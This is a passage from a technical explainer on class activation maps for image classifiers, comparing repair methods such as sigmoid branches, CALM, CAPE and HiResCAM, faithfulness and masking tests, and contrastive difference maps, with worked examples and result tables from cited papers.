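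Engineers already centre weights for a different reason. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies language models whose training collapses after going well for a long time. One remedy subtracts the average output vector after every step. In exact arithmetic, this changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. But computers store logits with limited precision, and if all the logits are very large, rounding can distort the small differences that determine the prediction. An extreme shift could alter an image classifier's outputs for the same reason.

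Centring is still a convention, and it compares each class with the average class. According to Kim and colleagues, 116 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Most of the classes in the average are therefore not dogs, so fur can count strongly for "Siberian husky" even though it doesn't help rule out the other breeds. Taking gradients after softmax also cancels the shift, but it brings back the problem that a confident prediction can have a very faint map.

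### A separate branch with yes-or-no outputs

The three published repairs go further and change how all or part of the network computes its scores. Oh and Noh leave the trained classifier unchanged and add a second output layer for the maps, with the same design as the original but new random weights. This layer uses a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), instead of softmax, so each class's probability depends only on its own score.

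Applying a separate sigmoid to each class score removes the freedom to shift all the scores by the same amount. Adding 3 to the dog score on image B raises its sigmoid from 0.95 to 0.998 regardless of the cat score, so the two sets of weights give different training losses.

The new layer is trained as a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, while the rest of the network stays frozen. On ImageNet, every training image is a "yes" for one class and a "no" for 999, so Oh and Noh count each "yes" 999 times as heavily as a "no". When the software explains an image, it uses the original softmax layer to pick the class. It then takes the new layer's weights for that class, sets the negative ones to zero and computes the usual weighted sum of feature maps.

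The tests used CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. Two measures, average drop and increase in confidence, compare the network's score for the predicted class on the original image with its score after the image is multiplied by the map, which leaves only the highlighted parts visible. Average drop is the mean percentage by which the score falls, so lower is better. Increase in confidence is the percentage of images on which the score rises.

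| Network and dataset | Average drop, CAM | Average drop, sigmoid CAM | Increase, CAM | Increase, sigmoid CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 44.17 | 13.86 | 14.76 | 18.42 |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Cars | 48.86 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 40.62 |
| VGG-16, CUB | 45.36 | 37.20 | 7.08 | 18.86 |
| VGG-16, Stanford Cars | 31.45 | 43.58 | 9.68 | 10.74 |

The gains with ResNet-50 are large, but on Stanford Cars with VGG-16 the average drop got worse by 12 points. Across the five map methods in the paper, average drop improved in 17 of 20 comparisons. The text mentions the two smaller reversals but not the 12-point one. Some comparisons are duplicates, since Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give identical results on ResNet-50.

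A map can also get a low average drop by covering more of the picture, because a map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged. Removing negative weights tends to enlarge the highlighted area. Oh and Noh tested how this step affects localization, but not how it affects average drop. The next table gives the percentage of ImageNet images with both the right class and a well-placed box.

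| Network and method | Original weights | Sigmoid, all weights | Sigmoid, positive weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.13 | 40.12 | 43.14 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04 | 43.24 | 44.68 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69 | 39.82 | 49.44 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14 | 41.11 | 40.34 |

For plain CAM, the sigmoid branch on its own made localization worse, by almost 8 points on ResNet-50. Localization beat the original only after the negative weights were also removed. This fits poorly with the method's stated purpose of restoring the meaning of a weight's sign. The results don't include the original softmax weights with their negative values removed, a comparison that would show whether the new branch is needed. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, however, most of the gain came from the branch itself.

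The method doesn't affect classification, because the old layer still makes the predictions. For ResNet-50, it added 21% to the training time, 18% to the time per image and 8% to the number of parameters. It is sensitive to the weighting of "yes" and "no" answers. When both had equal weight, localization with Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell to 9.28%.

### CALM

Kim and colleagues propose a network in which the map is part of the prediction. Their method, CALM (class activation latent mapping), assumes that the cue for recognising an image lies at one position on the grid, which nobody has labelled. One branch of the network estimates how probable each position is as the place of the cue. Another applies softmax at every position and estimates the probability of each class if the cue were there. Multiplying the two gives the map:

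p(class and position | image) = p(class | image, position) × p(position | image)

The probability of a class is the sum of its map over all positions. Suppose the first branch gives the top left a probability of 0.6 and the bottom right 0.4, and the second gives "dog" 0.9 at the top left and 0.2 at the bottom right. The dog map is 0.54 and 0.08, so the probability of "dog" is 0.62. The cat map is 0.06 and 0.32, which sums to 0.38. Adding the same number to every class's score at one position changes neither map, because softmax cancels it at that position.

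Since the training images have no labels for the cue's position, Kim and colleagues tried two ways of learning it. The first, maximum likelihood, raises the summed probability of the labelled class. The second, expectation-maximization (EM), uses the current network to estimate how likely the cue for the labelled class is to be at each position, then trains each position in proportion to that estimate.

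"Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution" used 191 pairs of bird species in CUB that differ in at most three body parts to test whether the maps find the right cue. For each pair, it subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the result fell on the parts that differ. The average precision was 34.3% for CALM trained with EM, 29.6% for CAM, and 27.3% for CALM trained with maximum likelihood. A map can therefore add up to the probability and still locate the cue less well than CAM does. A second test blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest. Blurring the pixels chosen by CALM with EM reduced accuracy most, though its lead on ImageNet was small.

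The new structure also affects how well the network classifies. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | CUB | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM, EM | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM, maximum likelihood | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The loss of about 4 points on ImageNet is considerable. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of the last step, which is a sum over positions, so earlier layers have to do more of the computation.

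CALM's maps also tend to cover only the small parts that identify a class. On CUB, the EM version had a localization score of 52.5%, compared with 61.1% for CAM. Adding up the maps for all 200 species, which together cover the whole bird, raised the score to 65.4%. The combined map is better for locating the bird, but it no longer explains why the network predicted one species.

### CAPE

CAPE (CAM as a probabilistic ensemble), by Chowdhury and colleagues, also builds the prediction from regions, but it needs no separate branch for location. It starts from the raw map of every class, with the bias added at each region. A softmax over the classes gives each region's class probabilities. A second softmax, over the regions, turns each region's average score across classes into a weight. The map value is the region's class probability times its weight, and the values for a class add up to CAPE's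 predicted probability for that class.

The region weights depend on the part of the scores that does not affect ordinary softmax. The table applies CAPE's formula to image B, first with the small network's original weights and then with 3 added to the weights for channel 2.

| Position | Region weight, original | Dog map, original | Region weight, shifted | Dog map, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
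| Top left | 0.487 | 0.464 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| Top right | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Bottom left | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Bottom right | 0.295 | 0.035 | 0.894 | 0.107 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.19 |

The ordinary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.731 in both cases. CAPE predicts "dog" with the original weights and "cat" with the shifted ones. The second prediction is correct, but only because of a number that the ordinary classifier's training did not determine. Applying the formula to an existing classifier therefore makes the prediction ambiguous too. Training the CAPE layer itself makes the region weights affect the loss, so the data can determine them.

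Chowdhury and colleagues train the CAPE layer in two ways. They either fit it to a finished classifier, starting from the classifier's weights and matching its softened probabilities, or train it alongside an ordinary output layer. In the second case, only the ordinary layer shapes the features. The CAPE layer needs one extra parameter, and its map takes about as long to compute as a plain CAM. The table gives their ResNet-50 results in percent.

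| Output layer | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet | Mean confidence, CUB | Mean confidence, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34 | 76.13 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| CAPE, fitted afterwards | 82.12 | 74.42 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| CAPE, trained alongside | 82.19 | 74.64 | 17.7 | 6.8 |

CAPE loses between 1 and 2 points of accuracy, but its confidence falls much more. The version trained alongside the ordinary layer is right on about three quarters of ImageNet's images, with an average confidence of 6.8%. Its map values add up to a probability, but that probability can't be read as the chance of being right.

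CAPE's maps separate similar classes well. On CUB, the highlighted regions for the two most probable classes overlapped by 75.9% with CAM and by 13.4% with the fitted CAPE. But CAPE did worse than CAM on average drop across all three datasets tested. Average drop rose from 21.2 with CAM to 22.2 with the fitted CAPE on CUB, from 12.6 to 17.5 on ImageNet, and from 17.4 to 27.9 on the leukaemia cells.

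Chowdhury and colleagues explain that CAPE suppresses regions that similar classes share, such as the torso of a dog, and that the network loses confidence without them. A variant called μ-CAPE restores these regions by using the scores before softmax. When trained alongside the ordinary layer, it reduced the average drop on CUB to 10.3. But it loses the property CAPE was built for, which is that the values add up to the prediction.

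### Which classifier a repaired map explains

A repaired map may be easier to interpret and still describe a different classifier from the one whose prediction someone wants to understand.

| Map | What its values add up to | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Original CAM | The logit, apart from the bias | The original classifier's logit |
| CAM with centred weights | The logit's distance from the average logit, apart from the biases | The original classifier |
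| Sigmoid branch | The new layer's score, apart from the bias, before negative weights are removed | A new layer on the original features |
| CALM | The class probability | A retrained network |
| CAPE, fitted afterwards | The class probability | A new layer on the original features |
| CAPE, trained alongside | The class probability | A second layer on features shaped by an ordinary one |

The fitted CAPE layer chose the same class as the original classifier on 89.3% of CUB's images and 88.1% of ImageNet's. On the rest, roughly one image in nine, CAPE's map for its own predicted class would explain an answer that the original classifier didn't give. Chowdhury and colleagues say that CAPE should not be used to explain the original classifier. Even when the two agree, they may have based the same answer on different regions of the image.

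Oh and Noh use the softmax layer to choose the class, so their method doesn't output two conflicting predictions, but their new layer might still give the chosen class a low score. Their masking tests offer some evidence that the highlighted regions matter to the original network, but that network doesn't use the new weights in its calculation.

None of the repairs makes the map follow the true label. Kim and colleagues define CALM's map for the correct class, but a new photograph has no label, so the obvious choice is again the predicted class. If CALM or CAPE classifies a cat as a dog, its dog map must have a larger total than its cat map, because the totals are now the probabilities that determine the prediction.

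## Whether the highlighted place is the place the network used

On image B, the small network's dog map peaks at the top left. A reader who sees the overlay will conclude that the network found its evidence for "dog" in that part of the photograph. This is true only if the top-left position of the feature grid raised the dog logit and the value at that position came from the top left of the photograph. When average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, the raw map shows exactly whether the first condition holds. Enlarging the map to cover the photograph assumes the second. In other architectures, Grad-CAM can fail on the first condition too.

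### From the grid to the photograph

A ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid. When the software stretches the map over the photograph, each grid position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and it is natural to assume that the value there describes that square. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) makes this assumption for a finer grid, equating each position with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

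But the value depends on a much larger area. The part of the photograph that can influence it, called the receptive field, grows with every layer because each convolutional layer works on small windows of the layer before. The code library for *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) lists a receptive field width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. With the offsets listed there for ResNet-50, the receptive field of each of the 49 positions covers the whole photograph. In principle, a highlight at the top left could reflect something at the bottom right.

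In practice, most of the influence comes from nearby pixels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. This is probably why enlarged maps land on objects as often as they do.

The usual training loss doesn't require the highlighted place to be the place the network used, though. If the last convolutional layer shifted every channel one position to the right, and the right-hand column had been empty, the pooled values, the logits and the map totals would stay the same, because pooling discards position. But every highlight would move by 32 pixels. The raw map would still account exactly for the logit on the grid, but the overlay would mark the wrong part of the photograph. The loss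 wouldn't penalize this shift, although nothing in particular about ordinary training would favor it.

### Averaged gradients

When a linear layer follows the feature maps without pooling, Grad-CAM averages each channel's weights across positions. In a made-up example, a channel responds to floppy shapes. In the training photographs, floppy shapes were usually dogs' ears near the top and cushions near the bottom, so the channel's weights for "dog" differ by position.

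| Position | Channel value | Weight for "dog" | Contribution to the logit | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 3 | −2 | −6 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The average weight is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is identical to the channel and is brightest at the bottom right, the place that counted most against "dog".

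HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It is the same calculation as the pixel-wise Grad-CAM that Li and colleagues compared with the logits:

H_c(x, y) = Σ_k f_k(x, y) · ∂S_c / ∂f_k(x, y)

If the network ends in one linear layer, the gradient at each position is the weight. The HiResCAM map is then the "contribution" column of the table, and its values add up to the logit minus the bias. The guarantee holds only for the last convolutional layer, and only if a single linear layer follows it. With several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee.

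Draelos and Carin measured the distance between Grad-CAM maps and the actual contributions in variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that had no average pooling. They trained these networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but only because its map is by definition the standard of comparison.

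Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. On the ResNet, its overlap with them was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM tends to spread the highlight beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. Choosing between the two methods by overlap would therefore have favoured the less faithful one. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM gave the misleading impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities in the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

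For many networks, the choice between the two methods makes no difference. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found only negligible differences between them on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. This is expected if average pooling directly follows the feature maps, as it normally does in MobileNetV2, because pooling gives all positions in a channel the same gradient, however many layers come after it.

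### A network with a wall

One way to test a map is to build a network that can't use part of the image and check whether the map highlights that part. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) does this first with a theorem and then with a trained network.

The theorem concerns a small, untrained network. One convolutional layer with V filters produces V feature maps of h by w positions, with negative values set to zero. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, shrinks them to h′ by w′. A single linear layer then computes the logit, with a separate weight for every position. The filters and weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², except that all the weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. The lower half of the image therefore can't affect the logit, apart from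 a thin strip near the boundary. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

where ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch that feeds the position. This bound is above zero wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the lower half.

Averaging is again the cause. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the sum of that channel's linear weights divided by hw. Only half of those linear weights are zero, so the result is almost never zero. Grad-CAM applies it to the whole channel, including the positions where the linear weights are zero. With the filters fixed, the weighted sum at a position is normally distributed with mean zero and some standard deviation s. Setting its negative values to zero raises the mean to s / √(2π). The standard deviation grows with the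 activity of the channels at that position, and the rest of the proof shows that this activity is unlikely to be very small when there are many filters.

The theorem is about an average over random networks. In any one of them, a position behind the wall is about as likely to be blank as highlighted. If Grad-CAM kept negative values, the expected value would be zero. The number 20 comes from an inequality in the proof, not from any change in behaviour at that point. The expected value doesn't depend on the side of the wall, so a patch in the unused half has the same expected value as an equally bright patch in the half the network uses.

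Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the use of untrained networks by citing research in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training. They also note that a single final linear layer has been common since ResNet. But a ResNet pools before that layer, so the layer has no separate weights for different positions, and the network can't have this kind of wall.

The experiment used a modified VGG16 whose last feature maps had 14 by 14 positions, with the next layer's weights for the lowest nine rows fixed at zero. The receptive fields of the upper five rows reach far down the image, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, can't affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

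They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal on each side of the wall. For one set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another from the same class. For the other, they used an image generator to draw two animals of the same kind, one above the other. They computed the map for the predicted class and divided its magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) in the unused strip by its magnitude over the whole image. The table gives the average result times 100. A uniformly bright map would score about 49.

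| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the methods highlight the strip much less than a uniform map would, but any highlight there is an error. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so gradients can't be the whole problem. All seven failing methods give each channel a single weight for the entire grid, although the network treats the upper and lower parts differently.

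HiResCAM scores zero because the gradients behind the wall are zero. Its map is blank for nine of the 14 grid rows, which is correct for the grid. Once the map is enlarged, however, the blank area covers 61% of the image, while only 24% of the image is unused. The other 37%, though blank on the map, can affect the prediction through the receptive fields of the upper rows.

The researchers built the wall and placed an animal behind it on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often Grad-CAM misleads on an ordinary VGG16. The plain CAM of a network with average pooling doesn't have this particular problem, because such a network actually gives each channel one weight for the whole grid.

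### Fine-tuning that moves the map

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately changed the maps of three networks trained on ImageNet by training them further with an extra penalty that depended on the map. They tried four penalties. The first pulled the highlight towards a frame around the edge of the picture, the second lowered the values where the original map had been strongest, and the third pushed the map's centre of mass away from its original place. The fourth was meant to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures that contained both.

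The table shows the results when the penalty used Grad-CAM. "Accuracy" is the percentage of ImageNet's validation images classified correctly. "Success" is the percentage of test images on which the map changed by more than a threshold the researchers chose. For the swap, the first success figure is for the elephant map and the second is for the fire engine map.

| Aim | VGG19, accuracy | VGG19, success | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, success | DenseNet-121, accuracy | DenseNet-121, success |
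|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 72.4 | – | 76.1 | – | 74.4 | – |
| Highlight the frame | 71.5 | 89.2 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 73.7 | 81.8 |
| Dim the strongest places | 72.1 | 96.0 | 74.7 | 99.9 | 73.1 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre | 70.6 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 67.3 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| Swap the two classes | 71.2 | 1.0, 70.0 | 75.9 | 76.0, 87.5 | 71.7 | 4.0, 0.0 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 2.7 points. The first three changes mostly succeeded, while the swap worked well only on ResNet-50.

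ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its raw maps add up to the logit, apart from the bias, even when they highlight the frame. In those cases, the positions along the edge of the last grid supplied much of the logit. Their receptive fields cover the whole picture, so earlier layers may have carried information about an object in the middle out to the edge. The edge positions may instead have raised the logits of all classes equally, which would not change the softmax output. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

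Heo and colleagues checked whether a modified network had started to use different parts of the image. They took the DenseNet-121 they had modified to dim the strongest places in its map, and altered parts of 10,000 images in the order given by the original map, by the new map or at random. When parts were altered in the original map's order, the old and new networks lost confidence at almost the same rate, so the new network apparently still relied on the same places. Following the new map's order reduced confidence less than following a random order.

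The motivating example is a company that submits an income predictor to a regulator. If the predictor relies on race, the company could fine-tune it until the explanations no longer show this. Adding small random noise to the weights of an altered network didn't reveal the manipulation. The regulator needs evidence besides the maps, such as the original network or the training data.

The result is less worrying for ordinary networks, because their training has no penalty that moves the map. But it does show that high accuracy alone is not enough reason to trust a network's maps.

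### Masking the highlighted region

Since the network's calculation is hard to inspect directly, most evaluations test the map by changing the image. A deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with the most highlighted, and records the probability of one class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score means the probability fell quickly, which suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a high score is better.

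*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* gives a typical result. Deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them gave a score of 0.081 for the predicted class, compared with 0.211 for a random order (lower is better). Grad-CAM++ drew tighter maps around the fingers but did worse, at 0.110. The network seems to have used the whole hand, so the tighter maps left out part of what it used.

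These tests usually track the predicted class, so a map can pass on a misclassified image. On image B, masking the top left of the feature grid lowers the dog logit from 3 to 0 and leaves the cat logit at 2. The probability of "dog" falls from 73% to 12%. The map passes because the network relied on the top left, even though the animal is a cat. The probability of "cat" rises from 27% to 88%, so the map would seem to fail a test that tracked the true label, despite having correctly found the evidence for the prediction.

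Recent evaluations handle this in different ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes only correctly classified images in its deletion test, so the predicted and true classes always match, but the results don't cover errors. One test in *Learn to Rank* (2026) tracks the network's accuracy as the most highlighted regions are removed. On image B, removing the evidence for "dog" would make the prediction correct, which would raise accuracy and count against the map. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) list the choice between predicted and true class among the decisions that can affect the outcome. They point out that faithfulness concerns the trained model and not the task, so it makes sense to test explanations even for a weak classifier. Their own classifier, which sorts breast MRI scans into three groups, was right 57% of the time.

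A useless map can also score well on some masking tests. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) introduced "Fake-CAM", which highlights the entire image except the top-left pixel. Its average drop (lower is better) was 0.15% on VGG-16, against 66.42% for Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, scoring 32.87 against 11.12 (on a scale of 0 to 100, lower is better), but on VGG-16 it did better on insertion, scoring 35.70 against 19.56 (higher is better). Poppi and colleagues therefore combine average drop with two other measures, one of which penalizes maps that highlight a large area.

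Masking tests can also disagree with tests of location. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI. Like Heo and colleagues, they added a term to the training loss that depended on the map, but for a benign purpose. The term lowered the loss when flipping or cropping the image changed the Grad-CAM map in the same way.

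| Measure | Ordinary training | With the map term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map's peak inside the tumour, % | 27.24 | 36.02 | Higher |
| Share of the map inside the tumour, % | 11.17 | 18.01 | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the masking tests did not consistently show that the maps had become more faithful. The differences on those tests are small, and the study used a single random seed. On this dataset, a highlight outside the tumour may also correctly show what the network used, because earlier research found that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other parts of the scan. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, although the map's peak fell inside the tumour on fewer than 13% of the images.

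### What replaces the masked pixels

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so deleting a pixel means replacing its value with another. The resulting image is unlike any in the training data, so if the network's confidence falls, the reason may be the missing evidence or the image's strange appearance.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 kinds of replacement, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. It ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and found the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. The paper shows that this can happen even in a linear model, where the score is the sum of the pixel values x_i, each multiplied by a weight w_i. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the score by w_i x_i. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by w_i /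 2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. The two replacements therefore favour different explanations of the same model.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but the reason is worrying: about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so a map scores well mainly by quickly bringing the image back toward that distribution. Most of the replacements weren't neutral either, since the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when the image contained only the replacement.

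Filling the removed area with realistic content doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but a program that fills in the removed area from its surroundings will paint new snow there. The prediction then barely changes, so the map seems wrong. Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each network, optimized to bring the input to the last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the biases are left in the logits. This removes more information than the usual replacements that make the image equally strange, but there is still a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image from looking strange.

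Poolpol and colleagues could avoid replacing pixels because their network was a transformer, which splits each image into patches and can skip some of them. The table shows deletion scores (lower is better) for two of their seven methods and for a random order.

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Patch skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
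| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, both methods looked no better than chance. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so even random patches quickly ruined the prediction. When the network skipped the patches, both methods did clearly better than chance.

Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM in every column. This doesn't contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, which covers only convolutional networks with a single linear layer after the last feature maps.

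*Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, although all three still produce unnatural images. Even a perfect replacement would leave the test incomplete because, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out, deletion and insertion don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. If a network confuses two breeds of husky, masking the whole dog will lower the score of the predicted breed but won't show which part of the dog made the network score that breed higher than the other.

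## Maps that compare two classes or use none

Someone investigating an error usually wants to know why the network predicted "dog" instead of "cat". The dog map shows what raised the dog logit, but some of that evidence may have raised the cat logit just as much.

### Why two maps can look the same

A plain class activation map depends on the class only through the classifier weights, so if two classes have similar weights, their maps are similar on every image. Suppose a network distinguishes huskies from malamutes. Its fur channel has a weight of 3 for both breeds, and its face-marking channel has a weight of 1 for "husky" and 0 for "malamute". In one photograph, the fur channel is 2, 2, 1 and 0 (from top left to bottom right), and the marking channel is 1 at the top right and zero elsewhere.

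| Position | Husky map | Malamute map | Husky map minus malamute map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Top right | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The single unit at the top right decides the prediction, but few viewers would notice it by comparing the first two maps.

Real classifiers have such pairs too. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, found that most pairs of classes had weights with little in common, but each class had a few others with similar weights. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM map for that species was nearly identical to the map for "grandala", another blue bird. Both maps covered the blue body, which raises both logits. The two species differ mainly in the colour of their wings.

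Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how common this is. They mapped the two highest-scoring classes on correctly classified ImageNet photographs and measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large but passed on DenseNet-201.

Grad-CAM's pass on DenseNet-201 depended on the layer used. The maps came from a convolution that produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so they left out most of the logit. Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet-201 as well when the maps came from the last normalization layer before pooling.

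A large overlap between two plain class activation maps need not be a failure of the method, although Williamson and colleagues treat it as one. If fur raised both logits, both maps have to highlight the fur to be faithful, but they don't show what separated the two classes.

### The difference map

The remedy is to subtract. For the predicted class p and a rival class r, the difference map is

D(x, y) = M_p(x, y) − M_r(x, y) = Σ_k (w_k^p − w_k^r) f_k(x, y)

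With sum pooling and no bias, the values in the difference map add up to S_p − S_r, the margin between the two classes' scores. Average pooling and biases require the same adjustments as for a single map.

For image B, the cat that the small network misclassifies as a dog, the difference map for "dog" against "cat" is

[[3, 0], [0, −2]]

The total is 1, so "dog" leads "cat" by 1. The top left put "dog" ahead by 3, and the bottom right reduced that lead by 2. The network found evidence for "cat", but not enough to outweigh the evidence for "dog" at the top left. For image C, the cat with strong evidence for both animals, the values are 10 and −9. The total is again 1, but this map shows the conflicting evidence, which the dog map alone did not.

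Adding the same δ to a channel's weight for every class leaves the softmax output unchanged. It also leaves this map unchanged, because δ cancels when one class's weight is subtracted from the other's.

The software usually sets negative values to zero. On image B this leaves 3, 0, 0, 0, which is identical to the ordinary dog map, so the evidence for the true class disappears. Showing that evidence requires a colour scale for both positive and negative values, or a second map with the classes reversed. Zhang and colleagues tried the reversed comparison and found that it could locate traits of the similar class in the target image.

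It also matters when one map is subtracted from the other. For the cat with folded ears in the first example, the dog map was 8, −2, 2, −1 and the cat map was −4, 6, −1, 3.

| Order of steps | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the raw maps | 12 | −8 | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| Remove negative values, then subtract | 8 | −6 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Remove negative values, divide each map by its peak, then subtract | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

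Only the first row adds up to the margin. In the last row, "cat" appears ahead although the network predicted "dog". A reader who compares two finished heatmaps by eye is doing roughly the calculation in the last row.

The idea is older than these methods. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) used Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?", with gradients that represent the difference between the predicted class P and another class Q.

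### Finer-CAM

Finer-CAM makes the strength of the comparison adjustable. If α_k^c is the weight that Grad-CAM gives channel k for the target class c, and α_k^d the weight for a similar class d, the new weight is

α_k^c − γ α_k^d

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 gives the full difference. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and average the new weights over the three most similar classes. To test individual rivals, they used the classes ranked second, third and fourth in the prediction. The method also works with Score-CAM and with LayerCAM, a variant that gives each position its own weight.

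A strength below 1 keeps some of the shared evidence, so the object stays visible. In the husky photograph, γ = 0.6 with "malamute" as the only rival gives map values of 2.4, 3.4, 1.2 and 0. The fur at the top left is at 71% of the peak, compared with 86% in the ordinary husky map and zero in the full difference.

But a strength below 1 also lets part of a channel shift through. If δ is added to a channel's weight for every class, the new weight becomes

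(w_k^c + δ) − γ(w_k^d + δ) = w_k^c − γ w_k^d + (1 − γ)δ

The shift cancels completely only at γ = 1. At γ = 0.6, 40% of it remains, and the bottom right of image B has a value of −1.2. Adding 3 to both weights for channel 2 raises this value to 0, and adding 5 raises it to 0.8. The map would then show a region that favours "cat" as evidence for "dog", although no probability has changed.

The experiments used five datasets of similar-looking classes, two of birds and one each of cars, aircraft and fish. For each, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. To measure the relative confidence drop, they masked the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest and recorded how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of the most similar class. Localization is the share of the map's values that fall inside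 the box around the object. Higher scores are better on both measures.

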